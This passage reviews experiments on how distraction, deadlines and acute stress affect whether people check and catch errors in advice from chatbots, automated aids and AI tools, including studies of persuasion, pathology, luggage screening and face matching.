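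Following the AI without checking may also have been reasonable, and Shaw and Nave accept that it can be. Checking is worthwhile only when p × q × L exceeds c. Participants had little reason to think that p, the chance of an error, was high, since GPT-4o gave wrong answers half the time only because the researchers had arranged for it to. L, the loss from an error, was small because little depended on a laboratory puzzle. Even with p at one half, copying every answer would have scored 50%, slightly better than the 45.8% that people scored alone, so copying was a bad policy only for those who could solve the puzzles.

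The errors still matter, because a reader who reasonably trusts a good source will pass on its occasional mistakes. People in this experiment caught only a fifth of the mistakes they were shown. The experiment doesn't show how closely people check an assistant that is nearly always right. At an error rate of 5%, giving each participant seven problems would produce about one wrong answer for every three participants, so a realistic version would need far more people or problems.

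### When the chatbot contradicts you

Researchers can tell whether an AI persuaded people or merely agreed with them only if they know what people thought before seeing its answer. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) recorded this in four preregistered experiments, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*. The experiments independently test the same interpretation as Shaw and Nave's work, but they are not a replication because they used different questions and a chatbot instructed to argue its case.

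Students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5. On the first four, the researchers had the model argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always argued against the student's original answer.

In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the last question, 95% of them switched to the chatbot's answer if it had been right every time before, and 61% did so if it had been wrong every time. Jones and colleagues had picked a question on which each student was very unsure, so about 40% would have switched by chance. In the second experiment, 128 students went through the same procedure but never learned the correct answers, and 90% switched after four rounds of good advice and 89% after four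 rounds of bad advice. They rated the consistently wrong chatbot as making more errors than the consistently right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale) but followed it about as often, so a researcher who had asked only about trust would have misjudged their behavior.

The third experiment made persuasion harder. For the last question, Jones and colleagues chose one that each of 420 students had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average, and had the AI support a wrong answer. Some students had a conversation with the AI, while others saw only a one-line message naming the supposedly correct answer. The conversation changed 42% of students' answers, and the message changed 17%. If people took an AI's answers with hardly any scrutiny, the message should have worked about as well as the conversation. The students were evidently responding to what the chatbot wrote, but not always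 to its reasoning, since flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success across the experiments.

Students could also tell good advice from bad when they knew something about the question. In the first conversation of the first two experiments, before the chatbot had any track record, it disagreed with some students on questions they had felt sure about. These students accepted its answer 84% of the time when it was right and 57% of the time when it was wrong. On the final questions, where students had felt least sure, they accepted right and wrong answers about equally often. They may have been trying just as hard to judge the argument, but without any knowledge to test it against.

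### Watching people work

Another way to detect checking is to record what people do between reading an answer and accepting it. Liu and colleagues logged the clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting of 77 people who used a chatbot to rank equipment for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarize a scientific article, and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had planted plausible errors in the chatbot's output. For instance, according to the article, sneezing flushes out particulates, but in the chatbot's summary it might flush out cells.

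On the article and trip-planning tasks, people who let few errors through tended to read the task carefully before they began. During the trip planning, they pasted text one to three times a minute and sometimes edited it afterwards. People who let many errors through pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and changed little. These are correlations, and people who edited more may have known more to begin with. The researchers also had to guess what people were thinking from their clicks.

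In the survival task, some people who relied heavily on the chatbot paused for a long time, went back to it with a question, and then accepted its wrong ranking. They had doubts and acted on them, so they did more than give the answer "minimal scrutiny". But the researchers had instructed the chatbot to defend its errors with convincing explanations, so asking it again produced no independent evidence. To check the ranking, people would have had to reason about the equipment themselves or look for another source.

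## Distraction and competing tasks

Checking a chatbot's answer takes attention that a person may need for something else. Suppose a lawyer compares a chatbot's summary with the original contract while she listens to a meeting. The meeting distracts her because it competes with the contract for her attention and working memory. Without the meeting, a contract full of cross-references might be just as demanding to check, but all of the demand would come from the check itself. A phone call that makes her stop checking is an interruption. After the call, she can give the contract her full attention again, provided she remembers where she was.

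Experimenters usually distract people by giving them a second task that has nothing to do with the first but uses the same working memory.

### Reasoning while remembering dots

De Neys's *Dual Processing in Reasoning* describes a 2006 experiment in which 308 psychology students in Belgium judged eight syllogisms. In four, logic and belief conflicted. For example, if all mammals can walk and whales are mammals, it follows that whales can walk, although everybody knows they can't. In the other four, logic and belief favored the same answer. De Neys randomly assigned the students to three groups. Before each syllogism, one group saw four scattered dots on a three-by-three grid for less than a second, and had to redraw them after answering. Another group saw three dots in a row, which are easy to remember, and the third saw no dots.

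Remembering dots lowered accuracy only when logic and belief conflicted, and harder patterns lowered it more. De Neys also measured working memory by counting how many words each student could remember while doing sums. On the conflict problems, students with four dots to remember scored lower than those with none, by 13 percentage points in the third with the best working memory, 16 in the middle third and 22 in the bottom third. The differences between the thirds could easily be chance. Each student had only four conflict problems, so these drops amount to between half a problem and nearly a whole one per student.

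The dots didn't merely make the syllogisms harder to read, since students would then have done worse on all eight. The results also count against the idea that people with poor working memory rely on intuition alone, because the dots would then have had no deliberate reasoning to disrupt. But the scores can't show whether distracted students stopped trying or tried and lost track.

### Right answers that come first

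*Fast logic?* (Bago and De Neys, 2017) collected an immediate answer and a considered one to each problem, to test whether people who end up with the right answer think of the wrong one first. Almost all of them should if all distraction did was switch System 2 off and leave people with System 1's wrong answer.

They ran four online experiments with a total of 419 people, using syllogisms and base-rate problems. In the first, they simply asked people to begin with whatever answer came to mind. In the second, people had three seconds to give that first answer, about as long as another group had needed just to read the problem and click on something. In the third, people gave their first answer while remembering four dots. The fourth combined the deadline with the dots, and people had to keep remembering the dots until they had given their final answer. On problems with a tempting wrong answer,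 the averages across the four experiments were as follows.

| First answer, then final answer | Base-rate problems | Syllogisms |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then wrong | 56.7% | 48.1% |
| Wrong, then right | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| Right, then right | 30.0% | 42.3% |
| Right, then wrong | 3.2% | 3.6% |

Most correct final answers had been correct from the start (75% on base-rate problems and 88% on syllogisms). People corrected only about one in seven wrong first answers on the base-rate problems and one in nine on the syllogisms. Those who changed their answers had been less confident at first and took longer over the second answer, which fits Thompson's idea that a weak feeling of rightness prompts deliberation.

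Distraction also didn't make immediate right answers rarer. On the syllogisms, people were right both times in 35% of cases in the first experiment, and in 46% and 50% of cases in the two experiments with dots. Guessing is one possible explanation, since a guess between two options is right half the time. Bago and De Neys reply that people who guessed would also have done badly on problems without a tempting wrong answer, and they didn't. That rules out widespread guessing, but perhaps not all guessing. The share of people who showed the same pattern on every conflict syllogism (always wrong then wrong, say) fell from 44% in the first experiment to 28% and 32% in the experiments with dots, as you would expect if distraction made some answers more random. The three-second limit is also less strict than it sounds, because people had about four seconds to look at the premises before the clock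 started.

The fourth experiment is hard to reconcile with De Neys's earlier result. People again had to remember four dots until they had finished, yet their final answers to the conflict syllogisms were right 54.5% of the time, compared with 41.8% in the experiment without dots or a deadline. The dot task may have been less demanding online, where people saw the dots for two seconds and chose the pattern from four options instead of redrawing it. Bago and De Neys also recruited people separately for each experiment, so the groups may have differed to begin with. The 2006 experiment is better evidence of the effect of distraction because it assigned students at random.

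The later experiments are more useful for showing where right answers come from. Distraction can reduce engagement or capacity, but neither does much harm to the answers of people whose first intuition is right. In *The Smart System 1*, Bago and De Neys (2019) ran seven more studies on the bat-and-ball problem and argue that right answers to it can also be intuitive. Meyer and Frederick doubt that most right answers to the problem are intuitive.

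### Rejecting what you know is false

Distraction can also affect how people treat a statement they have been told is false. *Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (Gilbert, Krull and Malone, 1990) starts from a disagreement between Descartes and Spinoza. Descartes thought that people can understand a statement before deciding whether to believe it, while Spinoza thought that people believe a statement as they understand it and need a further step to reject it.

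Gilbert and colleagues compare the mind to a library. Descartes's librarian reads each new book and tags it red if it is fiction and blue if it is nonfiction, so a book without a tag is one she hasn't read. Spinoza's librarian saves effort by tagging only the fiction, so she treats a new novel as nonfiction until she reads it. If both librarians finish their work, they classify every book the same way. But if something interrupts them before they read a new book, Descartes's librarian will say she doesn't know what it is, while Spinoza's will call it nonfiction.

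Gilbert and colleagues therefore tried to interrupt people partway through processing a statement. Thirty-five students read invented statements about the Hopi language, such as "a twyrin is a doctor", most of which were followed by the word "true" or "false". On some trials, a tone sounded three-quarters of a second after that word appeared, and the students had to press a button as fast as they could. The researchers call this an interruption, but it works as a distraction because the students had to respond while the word was still on the screen.

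In a later test, students correctly identified 55% of the true statements they had read without a tone and 58% of those they had read with one. For false statements, the tone reduced accuracy from 55% to 35%. Students judged 33% of the false statements with a tone to be true, compared with 21% of those without one, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. They don't seem to have been guessing "true" whenever they were unsure, because when they misjudged statements they had never seen, they called them false more often than true. Each student saw only two false statements with a tone, so the main result depends on about 70 judgments.

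In *You can't not believe everything you read* (Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone, 1993), people read true and false statements about a criminal defendant and recommended a prison sentence. According to the blog post *Do We Believe Everything We're Told?*, some readers also had to search for the number 5 in strings of digits that crawled past. These readers recommended an average of 5.83 years when the false statements excused the crime and nearly twice as much when they made it look worse. Readers who could ignore the digits recommended 6.03 and 7.03 years. Because both groups saw labels identifying the false statements, the experiment tested whether people use a correction, but not whether distracted people would spot the errors themselves.

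The effect may also depend on how much people learn from knowing that a statement is false. You learn almost nothing about a twyrin from hearing that it isn't a doctor, but you learn something unusual about a man from hearing that he doesn't own a television. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in *Believe It or Not*, showed 20 students a series of faces with statements of both sorts, each marked true or false. As before, a distracting tone made students misremember false statements as true, but only when they learned little from knowing that the statement was false. Hasson and colleagues suggest that people can remember the man without a television as an unusual, bookish type, so they don't need to store "he owns a television" and mark it as false.

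In their second experiment, 16 students read statements marked true, marked false or not yet marked, then quickly decided whether a string of letters was a word. Someone who believes that a man expects everything to turn out for the best should be quick to recognize "optimist". If Spinoza was right, unmarked statements should have helped as much as those marked true, but the students responded faster after statements marked true.

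These samples are very small, and failing to find an effect in 20 people doesn't show that there is none. But Hasson and colleagues found a clear difference between the two sorts of statement, which casts doubt on the claim that people automatically believe everything they understand. Distraction seems most likely to undo a correction that doesn't give the right answer. If so, telling a busy reader "the museum closes at 5, not 6" should work better than telling her only that 6 is wrong.

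### Missing an automated aid's failures

People who use an automated aid usually have to find its errors without anything marking them, often while doing other work. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people used a simple flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the gauges and corrected faults. People had to catch the faults it missed. The system's reliability was constant for some people and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were catching far fewer of its failures than the others. When people only had to watch the gauges, they caught failures very efficiently, and which system they had made no difference.

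*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in more detail what appears to be the multitask part of this work, with 24 adults. There were 16 faults every ten minutes, and the automatic system caught 14 of them when its reliability was high and 9 when it was low. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had moved out of place. After the first 40 minutes, people with the alternating system caught more than 80% of the faults it missed, while people with the constant system still caught few. The researchers then shut the system off for the last 20 minutes. People who had used the constant system improved, but they didn't catch up with the others.

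Surprisingly, it made no detectable difference whether the constant system caught 14 of the 16 faults or only 9, although people using the less reliable version had much more reason to look at the gauges. Only six people used each version, so the experiment could have missed even a large difference. Still, well-founded trust in an excellent aid can't explain the poor detection, because neither version was excellent.

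The instructions may explain some of the neglect. Parasuraman and colleagues told people to focus on steering and fuel, but also warned them that the system was imperfect and that they had to catch whatever it missed. Every look at the gauges took time from steering and fuel. But everyone had the same instructions, so the instructions don't explain why people did so much better with the alternating system.

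In another experiment in the same report, people who watched the gauges without an aid responded faster to faults when the computer took over the steering or the fuel, which suggests that reducing workload helps. This advantage shrank with practice, perhaps because people had learned to steer without much thought.

A chatbot's error may be hard to recognize even when you look at it, unlike a pointer in the wrong place. Participants in Shaw and Nave's laboratory study had no second task and still followed most of the chatbot's wrong answers, so removing distractions may not be enough to help people catch these errors.

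### Hard questions and AI advice

An experimenter could test how distraction affects the checking of AI answers by asking people to judge a mix of right and wrong answers while half of the participants, chosen at random, also remember a pattern of dots. The questions would have to be equally hard for both groups, and the experimenter would have to record whether people opened a source or worked out their own answer. Making the questions harder instead of adding the memory task would test something else, because people can get a hard question wrong even when they give it their full attention.

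In *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance*, Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues (2024) had 34 people identify objects in noisy images, first alone and then after seeing the choice of an image-recognition program that was right 80% of the time. They used scalp electrodes to sort the images by how much mental work each had demanded from the person viewing it. With the program's help, people did better on the less demanding images than either they or the program did alone, but on the demanding images they did worse than the program alone. By the researchers' measure, the odds of rightly rejecting wrong advice were about a tenth as high on demanding images, while people were no more likely to adopt right advice. Heat maps showing which part of the image the program had relied on made no reliable difference.

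Some of that tenfold difference may come from how Zhang and colleagues counted. When a person's first answer and the program's advice were both wrong but different, switching to the advice counted as over-reliance, while keeping the first answer didn't count at all. Suppose people switch to wrong advice half the time, however hard the image is. If all their first answers are right in 100 cases where the advice is wrong, they keep 50 and give up 50, for a score of 50%. If only 20 are right, they keep 10 of those but still switch 50 times in all, for a score of 10 out of 60, or 17%. People get more first answers wrong on hard images, so the score would fall on those images even if people were no more likely to follow the program.

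A larger trial, *Cognitive Load and Reliance on AI Recommendations* (Cao, 2026), also varies the difficulty of the problems rather than adding a second task. Cao plans to give about 600 people in China and the United States eight reasoning and decision problems each, some easy and some hard. Each problem comes with an AI recommendation that may be right or wrong, and the main outcome is whether people give the right answer. Cao registered the trial in August 2026, when it was still in development, and the entry contains no results. If the gap between people's accuracy with right recommendations and with wrong ones is wider on hard problems, that would show that the AI influences them more when they are struggling. They might still have checked its answers and missed the errors.

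## Time pressure

A deadline can cut deliberation short, make people choose a quicker strategy, or cause worry that gets in the way of thinking. Suppose you have ten minutes before a meeting to check a chatbot's summary of a 40-page report. You might compare the two line by line and get only to page 12 before the meeting starts. You might decide from the start to check only the figures. Or you might keep looking at the clock and take in little of what you read.

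Experimenters can partly tell apart the different ways time pressure harms reasoning. People who run out of time leave questions blank or give half-finished answers. People who choose a quicker strategy finish early but miss whatever that strategy skips. Worried people may do badly even when they have time to spare.

### Reasoning against the clock

If a deadline stops people from correcting their first thoughts, they should give tempting wrong answers more often. Jonathan Evans and Jodie Curtis-Holmes reported in 2005 that hurried people show more belief bias on syllogisms. Shaw and Nave cite their work as evidence that time limits reduce deliberation and make people rely on intuition. But given the reanalysis by Trippas and colleagues, hurried people may only have become more willing to accept believable conclusions, without reasoning any worse.

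Bilancini and colleagues tested the effect of deadlines on a six-question version of the CRT. One group had no time limit, another had 30 seconds per question, and a third had to wait a minute before answering. The percentages below follow from their regression results.

| Answer | No limit | 30 seconds | One-minute wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 43% | 36% | 49% |
| Tempting wrong answer | 43% | 44% | 39% |
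| Other wrong answer | 14% | 20% | 12% |

People with a time limit scored less than half a question lower out of six than people with no limit, and people who had to wait scored higher by about as much. Both effects are small, each equivalent to a *d* of roughly 0.14. Neither difference was quite significant once the analysis allowed for each person answering six questions, but the two timed groups clearly differed from each other.

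The hurried group gave more wrong answers, but hardly any of the extra ones were the tempting wrong answers. Bilancini and colleagues suggest that people misread the questions or became confused. This fits the timings from Stupple and colleagues, whose students took a median of 35 seconds to solve the bat-and-ball problem, so many people who could solve it would still be working after 30 seconds. However, the table shows only the net change. Some people may have switched to the tempting answer while others who would normally have given it made a different mistake.

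Bilancini and colleagues also report that the wait helped only men, and that the time limit increased the unusual mistakes only among women. But the effects did not differ significantly when they compared the sexes directly, so these patterns may be due to chance.

### A deadline with a chatbot

Shaw and Nave expected time pressure to make people rely more on AI. As in their first experiment, the 485 people in their second attempted CRT problems with a chatbot that was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. A random 228 had 30 seconds per problem, and the other 257 had no time limit. Everyone also did one problem without the chatbot. "Frequent users" in the table are the 315 people who opened the chatbot at least twice.

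| Measure | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Problems on which people opened the chatbot | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Followed the chatbot when it was right | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed the chatbot when it was wrong | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Frequent users' right answers, chatbot right | 80.0% | 71.3% |
| Frequent users' right answers, chatbot wrong | 20.4% | 12.1% |

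The deadline clearly damaged unaided reasoning (a *d* of about 0.35). Hurried people opened the chatbot slightly less often and followed its wrong answers about as often as before. Shaw and Nave conclude that the deadline shifted people toward either intuition or the AI, but these rates don't support the claim that hurried people defer more to chatbots.

People under the deadline followed fewer of the chatbot's right answers, although the deadline's effects on following right and wrong answers did not differ reliably. One likely reason is that they had only 30 seconds to type a question, read the reply and enter an answer. Shaw and Nave scored unanswered problems as wrong. If they also counted those problems as cases of not following the chatbot, some people who meant to copy its answer but ran out of time would have lowered the follow rate.

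Under time pressure, frequent users got fewer problems right when the chatbot was wrong, even though the follow rate hardly changed. To get such a problem right, a person has to reject the chatbot's answer and then work out a better one. Hurried people seem to have rejected the answer about as often but worked out a better one less often. The comparison is rough, because the follow rates cover only the problems on which people opened the chatbot, while the accuracy figures cover all of the frequent users' problems.

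Shaw and Nave also argue that an accurate chatbot protects people from time pressure, since the deadline lowered frequent users' accuracy by only 9 percentage points when the chatbot was right, compared with 14 points for people working alone. But this difference depends on measuring accuracy in percentage points. Frequent users with an accurate chatbot had about eight times the odds of a right answer that people working alone had, both with the deadline and without it, so the deadline reduced both groups' odds by about the same proportion. The frequent users had also chosen to use the chatbot, so they may have differed from the others to begin with.

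### Ten seconds to judge a tumor

Pathologists estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumor cells, because some genetic tests are unreliable when there are too few. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) had 28 pathologists, trainees and other pathology staff do this for 20 images. The participants first worked without AI, then saw the same images two weeks later with an AI's estimate. Both times, they had a 10-second countdown for half of the images.

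The researchers counted how often someone gave up a correct judgment after seeing wrong advice. A judgment was correct if it put the sample on the right side of a 25% threshold. This happened in 19 of 280 judgments without the countdown and 19 of 280 with it, or about 7% each time. With so few cases, the true rate could have risen or fallen by about four percentage points. The 7% is a share of all judgments, including those where the AI was right, so it doesn't mean that people caught 93% of the AI's errors.

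Rosbach and colleagues also measured how much weight people gave the AI's advice, from 0 (keeping their first estimate) to 1 (adopting the AI's). The average rose from 0.49 without the countdown to 0.55 with it. At those averages, someone who first estimated 20% and saw an AI estimate of 40% would give a final answer of about 30% without the countdown and 31% with it.

Even this small change may not be entirely due to the advice. Suppose you first say 40%, the AI says 50%, and two weeks later you say 30%. You have moved away from the advice, but the formula still gives it a weight of 0.33, because it divides your 10-point change by the sum of that change and the 20 points between your second estimate and the AI's. Hurried estimates probably vary more from one occasion to the next, and this alone could raise the average. To measure this effect, the researchers would have needed some people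 to make both estimates without AI. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which appears to analyze the same experiment further, gives averages of 0.48 and 0.54 and reports that people with more clinical experience gave the advice less weight.

When wrong advice overturned a correct judgment, the final estimates were off by an average of 19 percentage points without the countdown and 28 with it. Rosbach and colleagues take this as a sign that pressure makes automation bias more severe, but each condition had only 19 cases, which varied widely, so the difference could easily be chance. On average, the advice helped, reducing the typical error from 13.6 points to 11.7 without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

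### Searching luggage

In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2020) had people screen X-ray images of luggage, either alone or with an automated aid of high or low reliability. Participants had 4.5 seconds for some images and 9 for others. The aid's advice appeared before they inspected the image in the first experiment and afterwards in the second.

When the advice came first, less time made people less accurate whether or not they had an aid. When it came afterwards, less time reduced accuracy only for people without an aid. Time pressure never improved overall performance, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

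Later papers describe these experiments in opposite ways. Rosbach and colleagues cite them as showing that people rely less on a system when time is short. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, cite them to support the view that pressure causes over-reliance. Rieger and Manzey make neither claim in their own summary. They report how accurate people were, and accuracy can fall because hurried people accept bad advice, reject good advice or overlook a knife.

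A follow-up, *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021), came closer to observing checking itself. It showed 45 people each image for a fifth of a second, then hid it and had them uncover it piece by piece with a mouse. People given 10 seconds per image judged 90.4% correctly, and those given 5 seconds judged 83.7% correctly. When a bag contained no weapon, the hurried group moved the mouse faster but still stopped after uncovering less of the bag.

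An aid that was right 85% of the time also led people to stop searching harmless bags sooner. But the researchers found no sign that the deadline made people rely more on it. Not relying more on the aid was reasonable, because people did slightly better without it (88.3%) than with it (86.3%).

Rieger and colleagues note that earlier studies used much tighter time limits, which may have left people little choice but to follow the aid. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes one such study, by Rice and Keller in 2009. People with enough time often ignored a highly reliable aid and did worse than it would have done alone. Under time pressure, they followed it and did at least as well as the aid. Relying more on the aid helped in that study because it was better at the task than they were.

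Military studies are also mixed. Salatino and colleagues had 36 cadets and officers decide whether to launch drone strikes, with and without AI advice, in 4 or 15 seconds. They reported that the time limit didn't affect how often people attacked. People felt about 2 points less responsible on a 200-point scale when hurried, but that doesn't show they relied more on the AI. The same paper describes an experiment by Tatasciore and Loft (2024), in which people choosing uncrewed vehicles for missions caught fewer of an aid's errors with 12 seconds to decide than with 25.

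### Answering before the advice arrives

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) compared showing people AI advice with the question and showing it after they had given a first answer. Participants treated sick aliens by working through a list of rules to find the medicine that matched the most symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. In the larger of two experiments, with 316 people, about half worked with a timer and a suggested limit of 60 seconds per alien.

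When the recommendation came with the puzzle, people followed 41% of the second-best and wrong recommendations without a timer and 59% with one. When it came after their own answer, they followed 36% without a timer and 44% with one, a smaller and less certain rise. These results are the clearest evidence here that a deadline can make people follow more bad advice. Yet the good advice made up for most of the drop in scores caused by hurrying. People who got the recommendation with the puzzle scored 0.77 out of 1 without the timer and 0.74 with it, while people working alone dropped from 0.66 to 0.51.

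In the other experiment, 159 people worked with and without a timer in alternating five-minute blocks, and they did not follow bad advice significantly more often with the timer. After one timed block, people kept working fast without the timer. This made the effect of the timer harder to isolate, but it also suggests that people can keep hurrying after a deadline is gone, at least for a few minutes.

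Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 people whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person answered, saw an AI's answer, and then answered again. They earned 50 cents for each right answer. For a third of the reviews, they earned it only if they answered within 30 seconds. For another third, a wrong answer cost them 80 cents.

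People took about 20 seconds per review with the deadline and 30 seconds without it, which was faster than the deadline required. Haduong and Smith liken this to "choking", when anxiety makes people perform badly at an important moment. But they inferred the anxiety from the rushing, and finishing early is also a sensible way to protect a bonus. The threat of losing money made people spend 40% longer on their first answer, but they were hardly any more accurate.

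In Haduong and Smith's study, among people who received explanations with the AI's advice, those who were hurried were less likely to keep a right answer when the AI contradicted it, and also less likely to correct a wrong answer when the AI was right. Neither difference was statistically reliable, though overall accuracy did fall. Haduong and Smith say that hurried people relied heavily on the AI, and one participant admitted doing so, but this pattern suggests that they were also worse at telling right advice from wrong. People can tell apart the kind of reviews used in the study only about 55% of the time, so participants had little knowledge to check the AI against, with or without a deadline.

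In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. After the faces disappeared, participants said whether both photos showed the same person. They then saw the verdict of a simulated face-recognition system, which they knew to be right 92.3% of the time, and answered again.

People changed their answer on 17.7% of the pairs they had seen for 2 seconds and 14.8% of those they had seen for 10 seconds. The paper's title calls this greater reliance, but Hua and colleagues also give a simpler explanation. Hurried first answers were wrong more often, so they disagreed with the system more often. Someone who always sided with the system would therefore change more answers under time pressure without trusting it more.

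When the system was wrong, seeing its verdict reduced the share of correct answers by a relative 44% for faces shown for 2 seconds and 31% for faces shown for 10 seconds. The difference between the two durations was not significant, but each person saw only two system errors at each duration, so the experiment could have missed a real effect. People who called their first answer a guess changed it to match the system about a third of the time, whether the system was right or wrong, compared with about 7% of the time for people who said they were definite.

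### Why the results differ

*Offloading Score* (2026) cites "robust evidence" that time pressure makes people rely more on tools, and uses this premise to test a new measure of reliance on AI. The researchers gave 20 people one hour for a programming task and 20 others four hours, reasoning that a valid measure should give the one-hour group higher scores. But the studies cited include those by Rosbach and colleagues, Haduong and Smith, and Hua and colleagues, whose results are too mixed to support that assumption.

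Some of the disagreement comes from how long it takes to check an answer compared with following it. Under a deadline, checking one answer leaves less time for the next, and a check is less likely to catch an error if people can't finish it. In Swaroop and colleagues' experiment, people without a timer or an AI took an average of 86 seconds per puzzle, so following the AI's recommendation, which was available immediately, saved a lot of time. Shaw and Nave's participants had to spend part of their 30 seconds getting the chatbot's answer, so following it saved them less. In the face-matching experiment, the photos were gone before the advice appeared, so extra time would not have let people look again.

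It also matters whether people answer before seeing the AI's advice. Those who do will notice when the AI disagrees, which gives them a reason to doubt one of the two answers. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (2026) reports on a condition in which people saw the AI's advice only when it contradicted their answer. They kept a correct answer in 84% of the cases where the AI was wrong, and gave up a wrong one in 59% of the cases where it was right. That experiment did not compare deadlines, and answering first takes time. Swaroop and colleagues' hurried participants needed 55 seconds per puzzle when they answered first and 41 when they saw the advice immediately.

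The effect may even reverse, depending on which step people have to rush. Swaroop and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people answered, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answers. Giving them less time before the first answer did not consistently increase their reliance on the AI. Giving them less time to reconsider usually reduced it, perhaps because the first answer stands if time runs out.

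Deadlines at work often cover a batch of tasks. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists usually have a number of samples to get through, rather than a countdown for each one. Someone with an hour to review 30 AI answers could skim each for a minute and spend the remaining half hour on six five-minute checks. A countdown on every item mostly removes that choice, so we can learn little from these experiments about whether busy people pick the right answers to check.

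## Acute stress

Hurry and stress often go together, but a student may rush calmly through an easy quiz, and a patient waiting for test results may be stressed with nothing to do. Acute stress is the short-lived response of body and mind to a threat or demand. Experimenters mostly study acute stress because they can hardly assign people at random to chronic stress, which comes from a continuing difficulty such as debt. Anxiety, a feeling of worry or dread, is often part of acute stress, but either anxiety or stress hormones can rise without the other.

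### The stress response and the Trier test

The body responds to acute stress at two speeds, according to *Acute stress impairs decision-making at varying levels of decision complexity* (Doroc, Yadav and Murawski, 2025). Within seconds, the "fight-or-flight" response, which includes a release of adrenaline, makes the heart beat faster and the skin sweat. This response fades within minutes of the threat ending. Cortisol, a hormone that frees stored energy, takes some minutes to rise and stays high for 40 to 60 minutes after the threat ends. Someone who starts work half an hour after an argument with their boss may therefore have a normal pulse but raised cortisol.

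The standard way to cause this response in a laboratory is the Trier Social Stress Test. In Doroc and colleagues' version, people spend five minutes preparing a speech, five minutes trying to persuade two supposed experts to give them their dream job, and five minutes counting down aloud from 2047 in steps of 17. In the control version, they talk about their hobbies with no experts watching and count up from 0 in steps of 15. Researchers then measure cortisol in saliva to see whether the test worked. It doesn't work on everyone; in this study, 27 of 41 people had a clear cortisol response.

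The test could affect reasoning in several ways. Besides triggering a hormonal response, it may make people brood over a bad speech, which could occupy working memory much as a second task does.

### Working memory, flexibility and inhibition

*The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas, 2016) combined 51 experiments with 2,486 participants. It grouped the tests by the main ability each requires. In a typical test of working memory, people hear a series of letters and say whether each matches the one three places back. Tests of cognitive flexibility make people switch between rules, for example from sorting cards by color to sorting them by shape. Response inhibition means holding back a habitual action, and cognitive inhibition means ignoring distracting information. A negative number in the table means stress made people perform worse.

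| Ability | Effect of stress (*g*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | −0.20 | −0.33 to −0.06 |
| Cognitive flexibility | −0.30 | −0.58 to −0.02 |
| Cognitive inhibition | −0.21 | −0.38 to −0.04 |
| Response inhibition | +0.30 | 0.02 to 0.57 |

These effects are small. Stress impaired working memory more on tests that filled it close to its limit (−0.30) than on easier ones, where the effect was hardly detectable (−0.05). If the same is true outside the laboratory, stress should matter little to someone checking a single date and more to someone comparing several clauses of a contract at once. The figure for flexibility is the least certain, because it comes from six experiments with 280 people in total. Shields and colleagues calculated that a single experiment would need 330 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

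Cortisol alone doesn't explain these results. Shields and colleagues compared them with experiments in which people took cortisol as a drug. The drug impaired working memory at first and improved it later, whereas stress impaired it more the longer the delay between the stressor and the test. The drug had no detectable effect on flexibility or cognitive inhibition. Stress experiments that raised cortisol more did not find reliably larger effects.

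Shields and colleagues found, surprisingly, that stress improved response inhibition. Roos and colleagues questioned how they had sorted the tests, arguing that the Stroop task may belong under cognitive inhibition. The task does require people to ignore a word while naming the color it is printed in. In *Balancing precision with inclusivity in meta-analyses*, Shields and Yonelinas reply that people who do well on the Stroop task also tend to do well at stopping an action on a signal, so the two tasks probably draw on the same ability. When they left out the Stroop studies, the benefit of stress fell from 0.30 to 0.19 and was no longer quite significant. They attribute the loss of significance to having only four studies left, but the estimate had also shrunk by about a third.

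Roos and colleagues also objected to including experiments that had not confirmed a rise in cortisol. Shields and Yonelinas found no difference between those experiments and the rest, and some people who are plainly stressed don't produce much cortisol. In a separate commentary, Dang (2017) argued that several other tests were in the wrong category. One was the forward span task, in which people repeat a list in order. Dang considers it a test of working memory. Shields (2017) replied in *Response* that the sorting followed earlier research.

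The benefit of stress to response inhibition looks too fragile to rely on. Shields and Yonelinas point to two experiments with the same stopping task, one finding that stress helped and the other that it hurt. The harm to working memory is supported by more data and matters more for deliberation.

### Cortisol and the bat and the ball

*Exogenous cortisol causes a shift from deliberative to intuitive thinking* (Margittai, Nave and colleagues, 2016) tested whether stress hormones make people settle for the tempting answer. The researchers gave 83 men either a placebo, cortisol, yohimbine, or both cortisol and yohimbine. Yohimbine is a drug that increases the activity of noradrenaline, a close relative of adrenaline. The men took the three-question CRT 45 minutes later. Neither the men nor the experimenters knew who had taken what.

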